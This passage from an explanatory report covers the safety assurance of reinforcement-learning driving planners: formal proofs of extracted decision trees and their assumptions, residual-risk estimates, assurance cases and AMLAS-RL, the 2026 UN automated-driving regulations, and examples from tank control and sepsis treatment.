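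**Perception.** *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) mentions lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that produce false radar echoes. Engineers can add a bounded measurement error to the formula and let the solver choose its value at each step. As with the image-based monitor, this does not cover a vehicle that the car fails to detect. A false echo can also make the car brake for no reason, and the proof does not rule out a rear-end collision if the model contains no traffic behind the car.

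**Other drivers.** In the earlier example, one second of hard braking by the car ahead can turn every approach at 10 m/s into a collision. Assumptions about other drivers can also become false over time. Rueß and Burton point out that automated cars from different manufacturers may follow different norms of behaviour. A limit based on recordings of human drivers may therefore become invalid as more of these cars appear.

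**Vehicle dynamics.** If a simulator uses the same braking limit as the proof, no number of runs will show that the limit is wrong. Engineers have to measure braking on real roads, including wet and icy ones.

**Timing.** In the model, the car measures the gap, chooses an action and carries it out in the same instant. In a real car, the sensors, computer and brakes all add delay. Engineers can include a maximum delay in the model, but they must then show that the car never exceeds it, even when the computer is busy.

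**Code and solver.** If a programmer swaps two inputs or mixes up km/h and m/s in the car's program, the proof is still correct, but it covers a tree that the car does not use. Generating the formula and the program from the same file makes such mistakes less likely. Testing the program at states close to each threshold can also expose rounding errors. The solver may contain faults too, and a false report that no collision exists looks the same as a real proof. Some solvers can write out their reasoning for a smaller, independent program to check.

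### Estimating the remaining risk

If the proof is correct and the car runs the verified tree, the planner can cause a collision only when an assumption breaks. The remaining crash rate is therefore the rate at which assumptions break times the chance of a crash when they do. The figures in the following table are invented.

| Broken assumption | Breaks per million km | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million km |
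|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect every car and measure the gap accurately enough | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| The car ahead brakes no harder than the model allows | 20 | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| The car's own brakes are as strong as the model assumes | 2 | 4% | 0.08 |
| The action arrives on time | 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

In this example, the car has 0.4 crashes per million km. US drivers have about 1.2 reported crashes per million km, based on the figures Kalra and Paddock use, so the car would be about three times as safe. If the sensors failed ten times as often, its crash rate would rise to 2.2 per million km and it would be less safe than a human driver, even though the proof would be the same.

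Splitting the risk this way also makes it easier to measure, because broken assumptions are much more common than crashes. To show with 95% confidence that the sensors fail at most 4 times per million km, a fleet has to drive 750,000 km without a sensor failure. Showing directly that these failures cause at most 0.2 crashes per million km would take 15 million km without such a crash. Engineers can separately estimate the chance that a failure leads to a crash by causing the failure on purpose in a simulator or on a test track, though the estimate depends on how realistic the tests are.

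Regulators are interested in similar early warnings. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission study of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the car ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Adding the table's rows assumes that only one assumption breaks at a time. This can be too optimistic, as the combination of the sensor error and late braking shows. The total also treats all crashes alike. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion argues that a good average is not enough if the car drives negligently or shifts risk from one group to another. A car that protected its passengers but hit more cyclists could have a low total and still be unacceptable.

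### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

Bragg and Habli (2018) draw such an argument in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. Rectangles contain claims, rounded rectangles contain their context, and parallelograms explain how smaller claims support a larger one. A diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. The argument's main claim is that the learning system is "acceptably safe", and the context has to define these words, the system and its environment.

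Their argument covers a system that keeps learning while it operates, so it must show that every change is safe or that the system can switch to a safe state. An extracted tree does not change while the car drives, which makes the argument simpler. For a car on one motorway, the main claim might be that it is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Four smaller claims could support it:

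- The planner causes no collision while the model's assumptions hold. The proof supports this claim.
- The assumptions rarely break. The evidence comes from road recordings, sensor tests and brake tests.
- The car usually avoids a crash even when an assumption breaks. Engineers test this by causing failures on purpose.
- The program in the car behaves exactly like the verified tree. Code checks and tests near the thresholds support this.

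The other results of the pipeline also have a place in the argument.

| Result | Use in the assurance case | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | defines what counts as unsafe | that the list of hazards is complete |
| Environment model | states the assumptions | that real traffic meets them |
| Training records | show how developers trained and selected the oracle | that the tree is safe |
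| Oracle | reference for the tree's performance | anything about a car that runs the tree |
| Decision tree | lets assessors review the decisions | that reviewers would notice every fault |
| Test runs of the tree | show whether it drives usefully in more realistic traffic | that rare failures are absent |
| Proof | rules out collisions in the model | anything outside the model |
| Counterexamples and repairs | provide difficult situations for track tests | that the model includes every hazard |

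Rueß and Burton distinguish safety problems caused by a particular learning technique from those caused by the difficulty of the task. A network's unpredictable decisions are of the first kind, and extraction and proof can do much to address them. But even a perfectly understood planner must drive in an environment that nobody can describe completely. The resulting difference between what people want the car to do and what the specification requires is called a semantic gap.

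### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, provide a procedure for building this kind of argument. They adapted AMLAS, an existing method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, to reinforcement learning. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

1. Engineers define the system, its environment and the safety requirements for the learned component.
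2. They translate these into requirements that developers can use.
3. They write plans for training, internal tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. The developers design the reward, train one or more policies and select the best in internal tests.
5. The separate team looks for situations in which the chosen policy fails.
6. Engineers test the policy as part of the complete system and record its errors.

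Each stage produces part of the assurance case. If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, hit the obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers trained a neural network for this task. The verification team then ran 500 tests from random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

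The team also used a model checker. They grouped the vehicle's states by progress, remaining energy, and distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They then used 5,000 further runs to estimate how often the vehicle moved from one group to another.

| | Internal tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
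| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed the internal tests, the random tests and the model check but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The model check did not reveal these failures because it averaged over random starts. Its result is therefore a different kind of evidence from that of VIPER's solver, which checks every permitted start in its model. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

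Even the successful results are weaker than they look. With 500 tests, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, but the researchers compared it with an average of 15.5, which can include many missions that exceed 20.

The formulas also mistakenly use the number 2 for a collision in one place and for reaching the goal in another. As printed, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. The results suggest that the researchers checked the intended version, but the mistake shows how easily a formal requirement can differ from what its authors meant.

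AMLAS-RL has no separate stage for extraction, but a team could extract the tree in the fourth stage and prove it safe in the fifth. The independent verification team would be especially useful here, because engineers who design both the simulator and the environment model may forget the same hazard in each, and the tree will then pass every check. A separate team is more likely to include the hazard.

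Imrie and colleagues also describe an earlier safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical vehicle platform. Its developers applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing component. Starting AMLAS earlier is better because a team that discovers a missing requirement after training may have to retrain.

### What the rules require in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control. The two sets differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU members and Japan, and these countries recognise each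 other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for other countries, including the United States and China, which decide for themselves how to use it.

The binding regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

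Manufacturers must provide a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they also need an audited safety management system, credible simulations and other tests, continuous monitoring after release and a device that records safety data. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks.

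Neither Inside Global Tech nor UN News mentions a requirement for a formal proof or a readable policy. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes the regulation as technology neutral. A manufacturer could therefore include a verified tree in its safety case but would still need evidence about the rest of the car.

Three standards from outside the UN cover related questions. ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera sees poorly in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. All three leave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they provide evidence.

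Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to vehicles, which are left to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The European Commission must take these duties into account when it writes new rules under those laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets specific approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

| Rule or standard | Requires a formal proof? | Requires a readable policy? |
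|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart | apparently not; requires a safety case | apparently not; requires recorded driving data |
| ISO 21448 | no; analysis and testing of hazardous situations | no |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | no; an argument that the AI component is safe enough | no |
| UL 4600 | no; a safety case | no |
| EU AI Act | no | no; its transparency duties do not apply directly to vehicles |

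Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. The road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027. Proposed topics include safety cases and advanced verification methods.

Readability may become more important. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN experts examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include the difficulty of seeing how such a model decides and of finding the cause of an accident. The proposal could lead to special requirements for these systems, which could give readable planners an advantage. In the same month, the Netherlands suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes instead of technical requirements, which probably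 would not favor readable planners.

### How this compares with industry practice

The pipeline needs a clear boundary between perception and planning, because the tree's tests use named quantities such as the gap to the next car. In 2022, Rueß and Burton described this separation as usual, with neural networks often used for sensing and conventional software usually used for planning, though developers also used reinforcement learning for planning. A verified tree could replace the planner in such a car without changes to the rest of the system.

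End-to-end systems do not have this boundary. Their supporters expect them to respond more flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which would make them cheaper to introduce in new places. If manufacturers adopt these systems, extraction will become harder to use. A separate planner could still serve as a fallback, but it would need its own measurements of the surrounding traffic.

The studies described earlier tested readable driving policies only in simulation or on small robots, so they cannot show whether any company uses an extracted and verified policy in a commercial vehicle.

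The growth of robotaxi fleets shows that companies do not always need a proof of the kind SafeVIPER provides before they put cars on the road, although Plinge and colleagues write that autonomous systems cannot be deployed until they are truly safe and dependable. The practical question for a manufacturer is therefore whether a verified planner makes the safety case stronger or cheaper. Verification probably helps most if the manufacturer updates the planner often, since repeating a proof can take minutes, while repeating road tests can take months.

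Approving a car's parts separately could help suppliers of verified planners. The UK has proposed that the UN experts consider approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicles they go into. This could avoid repeated assessments, but the UK also notes that the requirements are hard to divide and that legal responsibility may become unclear. A planner's proof would add to this problem because it depends on sensors and brakes that another company may supply.

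### Other critical uses

Supporters can argue that the method suits small control tasks better than driving. Suppose a pump has to keep a 10 m³ tank from overflowing. At most 1 m³ of water flows in each minute, and the pump can remove 2 m³ in that time. A decision tree with one test switches the pump on for the next minute if the tank holds at least 8 m³. The level then falls whenever the pump is on, and it can't rise above 9 m³ while the pump is off. The tank therefore never overflows if it starts with at most 9 m³.

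The assumptions in this proof are also easy to check. The volume of water follows a simple physical law, and engineers can measure the largest inflow and install a second pump and a second level sensor. Unlike on a road, there are no other people who might behave unexpectedly. Reinforcement learning is unnecessary for a single tank, but it may help with a network of tanks and changing electricity prices, where good rules are less obvious.

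Critics can answer that many high-stakes tasks lack such a reliable model. Imrie and colleagues cite research on machine learning for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a tree recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A solver could prove that the pressure stays within safe limits, but only in a model of how patients respond. If researchers estimated this model from hospital records, it may be wrong for patients who are younger, older or sicker than those in the data. A doctor who hears that the policy is "proved safe" may question its advice less than an unverified policy's.

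Bragg and Habli warn that excessive safety constraints on a policy can reduce overall safety. In the sepsis example, a strict dose limit could prevent an overdose but also deny a patient the treatment they need.

Both arguments are sound, because they concern different tasks. The method is a good choice for the tank, where engineers can test every important assumption before they rely on the proof. For the drug, it is useful mainly for finding faults. If the tree recommends a dangerous dose even in a simplified model, researchers have found a problem without harming a patient. Imrie and colleagues similarly argue that building a formal model makes a team examine the task more carefully, even when the model is too simple to show that a policy is safe.

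Motorway driving lies between these examples. Engineers understand the physics of braking well and can measure it, but the limits of other people's behaviour are much harder to establish. A team can test its traffic model by counting how often real drivers exceed the assumed limits in recordings that were not used to build the model. If this happens several times an hour, the proof covers too little of ordinary driving to add much support to the safety case.
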